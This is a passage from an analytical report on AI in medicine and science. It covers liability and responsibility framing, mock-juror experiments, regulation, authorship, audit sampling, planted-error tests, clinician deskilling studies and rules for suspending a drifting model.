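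The arrangement is fairer when the named person could realistically have found the error. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's notes had the patient's own words beside each note, so it seems fair to hold them responsible for missing a symptom that the note left out. Radiologists in the German screening study had the complete images, but spent only seconds on those the software had tagged as normal. Someone who consults a chatbot may lack both the time and the knowledge to find an error. Hunton and colleagues point out that clinicians are likely to turn to AI for complex or ill-defined problems, where they should most doubt their own judgment, and that confident wording hides the model's uncertainty.

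The hospital has much control over how carefully a radiologist can read scans. If a careful reading takes six minutes and the hospital schedules 15 scans an hour, the radiologist has 90 minutes of work to do in 60. Some scans will get a hurried reading no matter who signs the reports.

Elish's objection is therefore strongest when the reviewer lacks time or information, and the reply is strongest otherwise. But the reply mainly supports requiring someone to explain each decision, and that person doesn't also have to take all the blame or pay the damages. A hospital could require a physician to explain every diagnosis and still accept liability itself for errors the physician had no practical way to find.

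### Telling doctors that they are responsible

Assigning responsibility in advance might also make doctors more careful. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 96 licensed physicians, who diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. Experts had rated five of the cases easy and five difficult.

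For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 1 to 7, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the software gave the physician the option to revise the first answer. Otherwise, the physician went on to the next case.

The researchers randomly assigned physicians to four groups. The descriptions below come from the study protocol, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, in the public trial registry ISRCTN.

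| Group | What the physicians read | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic responsibility | The AI's confidence level, with matching responsibility prompts. When their diagnosis differed from the AI's, a prompt to verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision | 0.717 |
| Full responsibility | Throughout the task, that the clinician alone was responsible for the final diagnosis, whether or not AI was involved | 0.596 |
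| Equal responsibility | Throughout the task, that the clinician and the AI system shared responsibility equally | 0.496 |
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 0.592 |

Physicians who got prompts at the point of disagreement were 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made almost no difference (0.4 points, −8.9 to 9.8). Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (−9.6 points, −19.9 to 0.7).

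People may make less effort when they share responsibility, which could explain the equal group's result. Liu and Wu consider this plausible but did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. It's also unclear what sharing responsibility with an AI system would mean, since software can't lose a licence or pay damages.

The comparison between the dynamic and full groups doesn't isolate the effect of responsibility either. Both groups read that the final decision was theirs, at least when they disagreed with the AI. But the dynamic group also saw the AI's confidence level and an instruction to verify the information, and either could have improved accuracy without changing how responsible the physicians felt. The result therefore supports a well-timed reminder to check more than it supports a particular division of liability.

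Liu and Wu go too far in suggesting that the full group's result contradicts the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which makes the physician answerable for everything. The confidence interval allows for a gain or loss of almost ten points, and physicians in the control group probably assumed they were responsible anyway.

The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, yet the equal group had the lowest accuracy and the dynamic group the highest. The study's outcomes don't include how often the AI was right, so readers can't tell whether the dynamic group followed more good advice, resisted more bad advice, or both.

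The researchers also measured calibration, the gap between a physician's confidence and actual correctness, where 0 is a perfect match. The gap averaged 0.040 in the dynamic group, 0.150 in the control group, 0.193 in the full group and 0.383 in the equal group. The dynamic group's figure is hard to believe if the researchers calculated the gap separately for each case. About 28% of this group's diagnoses were wrong, so even if the physicians had rated their confidence at 7 for every correct diagnosis, their ratings for the wrong ones would have had to average below 2. The figure makes more sense if the researchers compared each physician's average confidence with their share of correct answers, because a small gap is much easier to achieve that way.

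All of these estimates are uncertain because each group had only 24 physicians. The equal group sizes are also odd. Liu and Wu describe simple randomization of 105 people, and they later excluded nine for failing attention checks. Assigning 96 people at random would produce four groups of exactly 24 only about one time in a thousand. The platform may have recruited until each group was full, but Liu and Wu don't describe such a rule.

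The online cases were far from ordinary practice. The session took about ten minutes, according to the registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026). That leaves less than a minute for each case, including reading the AI's reasoning, whereas doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial took about 11 minutes per case. A prompt to verify might help people rushing through an online task more than it would help a doctor with a patient. Liu and Wu also warn that prompts could lose their effect over time through alert fatigue.

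The trial was registered late. Data collection ended in January 2026, but the researchers didn't apply to the registry until 22 April, two weeks after submitting the paper. Registering a trial in advance makes it difficult to change the main outcome after seeing the results. Liu and Wu say they recorded their plan on another platform, AsPredicted, before collecting any data. The protocol says only that they did so "before formal analysis", which is a weaker assurance. It lists unfinished tasks as grounds for exclusion, but not failed attention checks.

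The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low and granted an exception to the usual rule, but advised readers to assess claims about the main outcomes carefully. Although this doesn't show that the researchers changed their plan, it means a larger trial, registered in advance, should repeat the result before a hospital relies on it.

### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Few malpractice cases involving AI have public verdicts, so researchers have asked ordinary people to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing a chest abnormality.

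Each participant read one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist used an AI system that had either found the problem or missed it too, and some gave the system's error rate. Brown University reports the following results for the brain bleed.

| Version | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
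| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly when the AI was right. Information about errors helped the radiologist's defence, perhaps because it reminded participants that scans can be hard to read. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suggests people often assume AI gets everything right.

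Hindsight probably contributes too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors struggle to excuse the specialist who missed it. An AI tool may have pointed out the abnormality to the radiologist before the decision, and the hospital's records may prove it.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a brain scan that an AI had correctly flagged. Depending on the version, the radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or read it first without the AI and then again with it.

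Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) after a single reading and in 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two, a difference of about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but these counts give 41%.

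The second figure is close to the 56% in the no-AI version of the earlier experiment, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI. But the two versions differed in both the number of readings and whether the radiologist formed an opinion first, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered. A hospital might also adopt a hasty first reading just for legal protection, which would do little for patients.

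These findings could make radiologists reluctant to override the AI for fear of liability, which would reinforce automation bias. Suppose a radiologist doubts 100 of its warnings, and two of them are real bleeds. Overriding all 100 would spare 98 people unnecessary tests, but a court would hear only from the two whose bleeds were missed, if they sued, and most jurors in these experiments would side with them. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI push radiologists to agree, and that patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests.

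In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose cancer patient was harmed after the physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of lay juries.

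In the scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer gets either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and her condition worsens. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose she received.

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
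|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a 7-point scale.)

US adults rated physicians 0.42 points higher when the AI supported the dose they gave, whether or not it was the standard one, and 0.29 points higher when they gave the standard dose. They gave the lowest ratings to physicians who departed from both standard care and the AI's advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI in personalized treatment.

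The differences are modest, and every average is above the middle of the scale. Rating reasonableness is also different from reaching a verdict. The researchers kept only 1,202 of 2,291 US participants after excluding people who failed attention checks or did not finish, and the 248 German physicians came from four academic hospitals. Participants in all of these experiments read a short description of the case. Real jurors hear competing experts and argue with each other, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of AI.

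### Rules for clinical AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and reject an output or stop the system. Developers must build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the user to put in place. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

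In the missed-bleed case, these rules would give the developer and the hospital their own duties, so the radiologist's signature would not be the only safeguard. The rules don't determine who would compensate the patient.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which included medical devices under the original Act.

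In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many diagnostic programs as medical devices. Software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions, which the agency explains in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued in January 2026. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify, so the software that missed the bleed would count as a device.

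The condition concerns what the software makes possible, whether or not clinicians use it. A program could display its reasons and sources to a doctor who has no time to read them. Doctors who do read them may still follow wrong advice, as clinicians did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

Several US states have passed laws about which decisions AI may make:

- Texas lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis, but since September 2025 has required them to review the records it creates.
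- California has required since January 2025 that a licensed clinician make the decision when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. The insurer can't leave that decision to AI.
- Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, a law that AJMC (2026) cites in its coverage of healthcare AI. Licensed therapists may still use AI for supporting tasks such as administration.

Utah has gone in the other direction with its prescription-renewal pilot, in which physicians are due to review less of the agent's work over time. The laws in Texas, California and Illinois mainly determine who must do a task. A Texas doctor, for example, must review an AI-written record, but the law can't ensure that the hospital gives the doctor enough time to do it well.

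### Authorship and credit in science

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not allow chatbots to be listed as authors because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Human authors must disclose how they used AI and remain responsible for anything it produced. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in many fields, takes the same position.

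In an ordinary example, Liu and Wu disclose that they used ChatGPT and other tools to edit the language of their paper, and state that they checked the results and are solely responsible for the content. This is a reasonable promise for language editing, because authors can compare the edited sentences with what they meant.

The promise is harder to keep when an agent has designed the analysis, written the code and drafted the conclusions. ICMJE requires every author to be accountable for the whole work, which includes making sure that questions about any part of it are investigated, and expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for each part. If an agent did the statistics, a human author has to be able to answer for them. A chemist who can't follow the code may be in much the same position as Elish's operators, with their name on a result they could not properly check.

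Scientists usually have more choice than a radiologist on a night shift. They can delay the paper, recruit a statistician or remove a claim that nobody on the team can defend. This makes it easier to justify holding authors responsible for an AI agent's errors, provided their employer doesn't require more papers than they can check.

Responsibility for a correct result brings credit, which can also be difficult to divide. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

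A ban on AI authors can't resolve this dispute, because both sides include people who could claim credit. The important question is what Claude contributed beyond the information it was given. A model can reword a person's idea, as the chatbot in Everett and colleagues' trial seemed to do. Dated records of the group's findings, the prompts and Claude's answers could show which ideas came first and from whom. People would still have to divide the credit between four years of groundwork and the step that completed it.

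## Auditing the workflow and keeping reviewers skilled

Dated records can help settle who deserves credit for a discovery and can show whether reviewers improve a model's output. A hospital or laboratory that keeps only the signed result can't tell what its reviewers changed.

### What to record for each case

An audit needs at least five things from each case:

- The person's first judgment, if they made one before seeing the model's output.
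- The model's output, with its version and settings, such as the threshold for an alert.
- The final decision and who made it.
- The reason for any override.
- The correct answer, once someone learns it, and how they learned it.

In the table, a radiologist first sees no bleed on a brain scan, and the model then reports one.

| Final decision | Truth | Effect of the radiologist's response |
|---|---|---|
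| Bleed | Bleed | A helpful change of mind |
| Bleed | No bleed | A harmful change of mind |
| No bleed | No bleed | A helpful override |
| No bleed | Bleed | A harmful override |

An override rate combines the last two cases and leaves out the first two, so it can't show whether reviewers are fixing errors or creating them. The full record can be used to tell which is happening and to calculate the adoption and resistance rates.

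Some workflows have no first judgment to store. When a model drafts a note, the clinic can keep the original draft with the signed version. When an AI agent does research, the laboratory can keep the files from each checkpoint and the changes the researcher requested. To keep overriding easy, reviewers can choose from a short menu of reasons, such as a poor image, information the model lacked, or a different reading of the same evidence.

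The correct answer is the hardest part of the record to get, because it may arrive years later and doctors order confirming tests mostly for patients who already look ill. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, warn that datasets limited to patients with complete tests may leave out low-risk nodules, for which avoiding a biopsy matters most. The record should therefore mark unconfirmed cases as unknown, because counting them as correct would raise the model's score with every undetected miss.

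### Sampling cases that no person has read

Suppose software closes cases by itself, and auditors find no misses in a random sample of 3,000 of these cases. If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample this size would contain no misses only about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000). The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. In general, the bound after *n* cases without a miss is about 3/*n*.

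This result may mean very little for a rare condition. If 1 in 1,000 people have the condition, software that cleared everyone would also have a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, so the clean audit can't rule out that the software misses every case.

Random audits can also miss rare errors in breast screening. In the German screening study, radiologists found cancer in only about 1 in 7,700 of the examinations the software had tagged as normal. A random sample of 3,000 such examinations would have about a two in three chance of containing none of those cancers. To bring the upper bound on the miss rate down to 1 in 10,000, auditors would have to read about 30,000 cases and find no missed cancers.

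A hospital can learn more from the same effort by reading a larger share of the cases near the threshold, where misses are more likely. Suppose the software closes 50,000 very low-risk cases and 10,000 borderline ones. Auditors read 1,000 of the first group and find no misses, then read 2,000 of the second and find four. Each borderline case they read represents five, so the best estimate is 20 misses in that group. The very low-risk group could still contain up to 150 misses.

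The hospital can also run the software on past patients known to have had the disease. If it would have closed none of 300 confirmed cancer cases, the upper bound on the share of cancers it would close is 1%, which is a more direct measure of the risk to patients. But this test only includes cancers that somebody found, so it may leave out the kind that both people and software miss.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they notice only 80% of the misses in the cases they check, the upper bound on the miss rate after 3,000 clean cases rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. The same arithmetic applies when researchers check the abstracts that a model has excluded from a literature review. If the model excluded 60,000 abstracts and a sample of 3,000 was clean, it could still have wrongly excluded up to about 60 papers, even if the researchers overlooked nothing in the sample.

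### Tests with planted errors

Sampling measures the model's errors. To find out whether reviewers catch them, an organisation can plant known errors for reviewers to find. If they catch 14 of 20, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 46% to 88%, so they might miss more than half of such errors or only about one in eight. If they catch 56 of 80, the rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 59–80%. Twenty planted errors are enough to reveal a very poor review process, but too few to rank individual reviewers or detect a modest decline.

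In a clinic, the safest way to test a reviewer is to use an archived case with a confirmed outcome and an invented patient identity. The case appears in the ordinary worklist with a wrong model output. The software holds the signed report to keep it out of patient records, the pharmacy and the billing system, then displays a notice that the case was a test. Nobody should plant an error in a living patient's file, because the safeguard meant to remove it could fail. Test cases take up reading time, so the hospital should avoid adding them when urgent patients are waiting.

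A laboratory can plant errors in a copy of a project, for example by swapping two labels in a dataset. Someone outside the review keeps a list of the changes, and the software blocks anyone from merging the copy into the real project. Without these precautions, a planted error could end up in a published paper or in another model's training data.

Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. If one output in 100 is normally wrong and planted errors raise this to one in ten, reviewers may search harder than usual, and the test will overstate the share of errors they normally catch. The test should also include correct outputs, to show how often reviewers reject them.

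### Detection before and after AI in Poland

Planted errors measure how well people review a model's output. A hospital also needs to know how well they work without the model, especially if they are the backup when it fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

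After the software was introduced, it was switched on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

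| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A before-and-after comparison without a control group cannot establish that AI caused the drop, though Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* presents the drop as a demonstration of how quickly AI can erode ability.

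Much changed besides the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, and doctors find far fewer adenomas in younger people. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the centres introduced AI. But they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

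The endoscopists may also have inspected the bowel more quickly, which would lower detection without any loss of skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the camera.

The results with AI make the explanation less clear. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations, also below the original 28.4%, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, detection with AI might have fallen less. Different patients, faster work, or doctors paying less attention whether the software was on or off could explain a fall in both groups.

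Detection also fell most at the two centres with the highest initial rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so any loss in detection may have involved less dangerous growths.

The researchers call their study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it, which appears alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. That seems right, because the study is a good reason to measure unaided performance but weak evidence that AI reduced it.

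### Later studies of unaided detection

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

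| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. But the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

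Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results also differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm to unaided work might therefore be temporary.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection rates when doctors performed examinations without AI. The study had three years of follow-up and included more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, according to an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. The study took place at one centre, and its team included developers of the software.

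A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found large adenomas more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. That is possible, but patients were not randomly assigned, so the group without AI may have included more patients with cancer.

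*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three senior radiologists' readings of the same 980 chest scans at different times, which avoided differences between patients. Before their hospital introduced AI, the radiologists reported at least one lung nodule in 37.8% of scans. After using AI for about 26 months, they stopped and reread the scans unaided, reporting nodules in 26.5%. After three months without AI, the figure was 43.2%.

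The fall and recovery are consistent with a temporary effect. But nobody established which nodules were real, so fewer reported nodules could mean more misses or fewer false alarms. The original readings were part of ordinary care, while the rereadings used the images alone. By the third reading, the radiologists may also have remembered some of the scans. The study had no comparison group that kept using AI or had never used it.

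### Learning while the model does the work

Trainees and researchers who are new to a method may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial of 52 software engineers by the AI company Anthropic. The engineers did a coding task with unfamiliar tools, and half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, they averaged 50% with AI and 67% without it, according to Scientific American. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs.

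*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked students to recall a line of code they had just submitted. Among those who worked without AI, 85% recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. Two days later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. On one task, the group without AI had worked nearly twice as long, so the extra time with the code may explain some of the difference.

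In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the larger of two such experiments, these participants solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had AI.

| How participants said they used the AI | Problems solved after its removal |
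|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 76% |
| Not at all | 89% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores. Participants who ignored the assistant scored higher than the group without AI, which suggests they were more able or more motivated to begin with.

A trial with about 1,000 high-school students tested the design of the assistant more directly. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reports that students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had practised without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. By contrast, Fan also describes a trial in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores, with the gains concentrated among people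 who asked it to explain concepts.

Results from medical training are more encouraging but limited. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI detection later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but it included only six endoscopists. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees learned to stitch a kidney wound with software that showed them an expert's movements, and they kept their advantage over the control group in sessions without guidance. Unlike a chatbot that supplies the answer, this software left the stitching to the trainees.

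People's work with AI is a poor guide to what they have learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that scores with AI overestimated how well people would later do without it. A supervisor who sees only a trainee's assisted reports may therefore promote the trainee to reviewer too early.

### Countermeasures

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Another letter on the Polish study proposes AI-free sessions and competency tests for trainees. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now", and the evidence for each proposal is indirect.

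| Proposal | Closest test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided work | Three radiologists reported more nodules after three months without AI | Whether the nodules were real, and whether a few hours a month would be enough |
| Rotation between AI and unaided days | The Polish centres alternated by date, and detection on unaided days was lower than before AI | Whether using AI every day would have been worse |
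| Training cases without AI | The stitching trainees kept their gains in unguided sessions | Whether practice cases preserve a skill that experienced staff already have |
| Hints instead of answers | High-school students showed no detectable loss | Whether the same holds for clinicians and scientists |

The Polish result doesn't support rotation. If AI caused the fall, frequent days without it didn't prevent that, and if something else was the cause, the study provides no evidence that rotation is necessary.

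Practice cases with known answers seem the most sensible choice for now, because they also serve as an audit. A radiologist could read 20 archived scans a month without AI, then see the correct answers. Patients would face no risk, and after a year the department would have 240 unaided readings for each radiologist. Unaided work with real patients is harder to justify if the model clearly improves care. In that case, the radiologist can record an unaided reading before checking it with AI.

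### When to add review, suspend the model or go back

Drift is a change over time in a model, its inputs or its users that makes earlier test results unreliable. Even a change of camera can affect a model's performance. Li and Wang describe a model that scored 0.978 on scanner images of 100 thyroid slides and 0.895 on smartphone images of the same slides, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a sepsis model that scored 0.63 on the same scale in an outside evaluation, when hospitals were already using it.

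A clinic needs to decide in advance how many errors should trigger a response, or staff may explain away each bad month. Suppose auditors check 500 outputs a month and normally find about five errors. They would find ten or more by chance in about 3% of months, so ten is a reasonable trigger for more review. Fifteen or more would almost never occur by chance and could trigger suspension.

Monthly limits can miss a slow decline. If the counts are 7, 9, 8, 9 and 9, no month reaches the limit of ten, but the total is 42 errors against an expected 25. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects this by adding up each month's excess over a chosen level and never letting the total fall below zero. With a level of 7, the running total goes 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, so an alarm set at 6 sounds in the fifth month. Okumura and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to track endoscopists' detection rates, and the method works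 equally well for a model's errors.

The rules below use these invented numbers. A clinic would set its own according to how much harm an error does.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model version, scanner, laboratory method or patient group | Test the model on stored cases, then have people read every case until a fresh sample passes |
| Alerts or overrides move outside their usual weekly range | Check the inputs and double the audit sample |
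| Ten errors in a month, or a CUSUM total above 6 | Stop the model from closing cases of the affected kind without a person |
| Fifteen errors in a month, or one serious miss with a cause that could recur | Suspend the model for the affected cases |
| Reviewers' results on planted errors or unaided cases fall below a set minimum | Add a second reviewer and more practice cases |
| Nobody finds the cause within two weeks of suspension | Return to the earlier workflow until the model passes a new test |

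The override rate is useful here, because a sudden change gives the clinic a reason to look at the cases.

Suspending a model has its own risks. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, the radiologists reported the fewest nodules just after they stopped using AI. If that reflects missed nodules, patients most need a second reader in the weeks after a suspension. A screening programme that has used a model to cut the number of readings, as MASAI did, may no longer employ enough radiologists to provide one. It would need an agreement with another hospital or a plan to postpone routine examinations, and it should rehearse working without the model.
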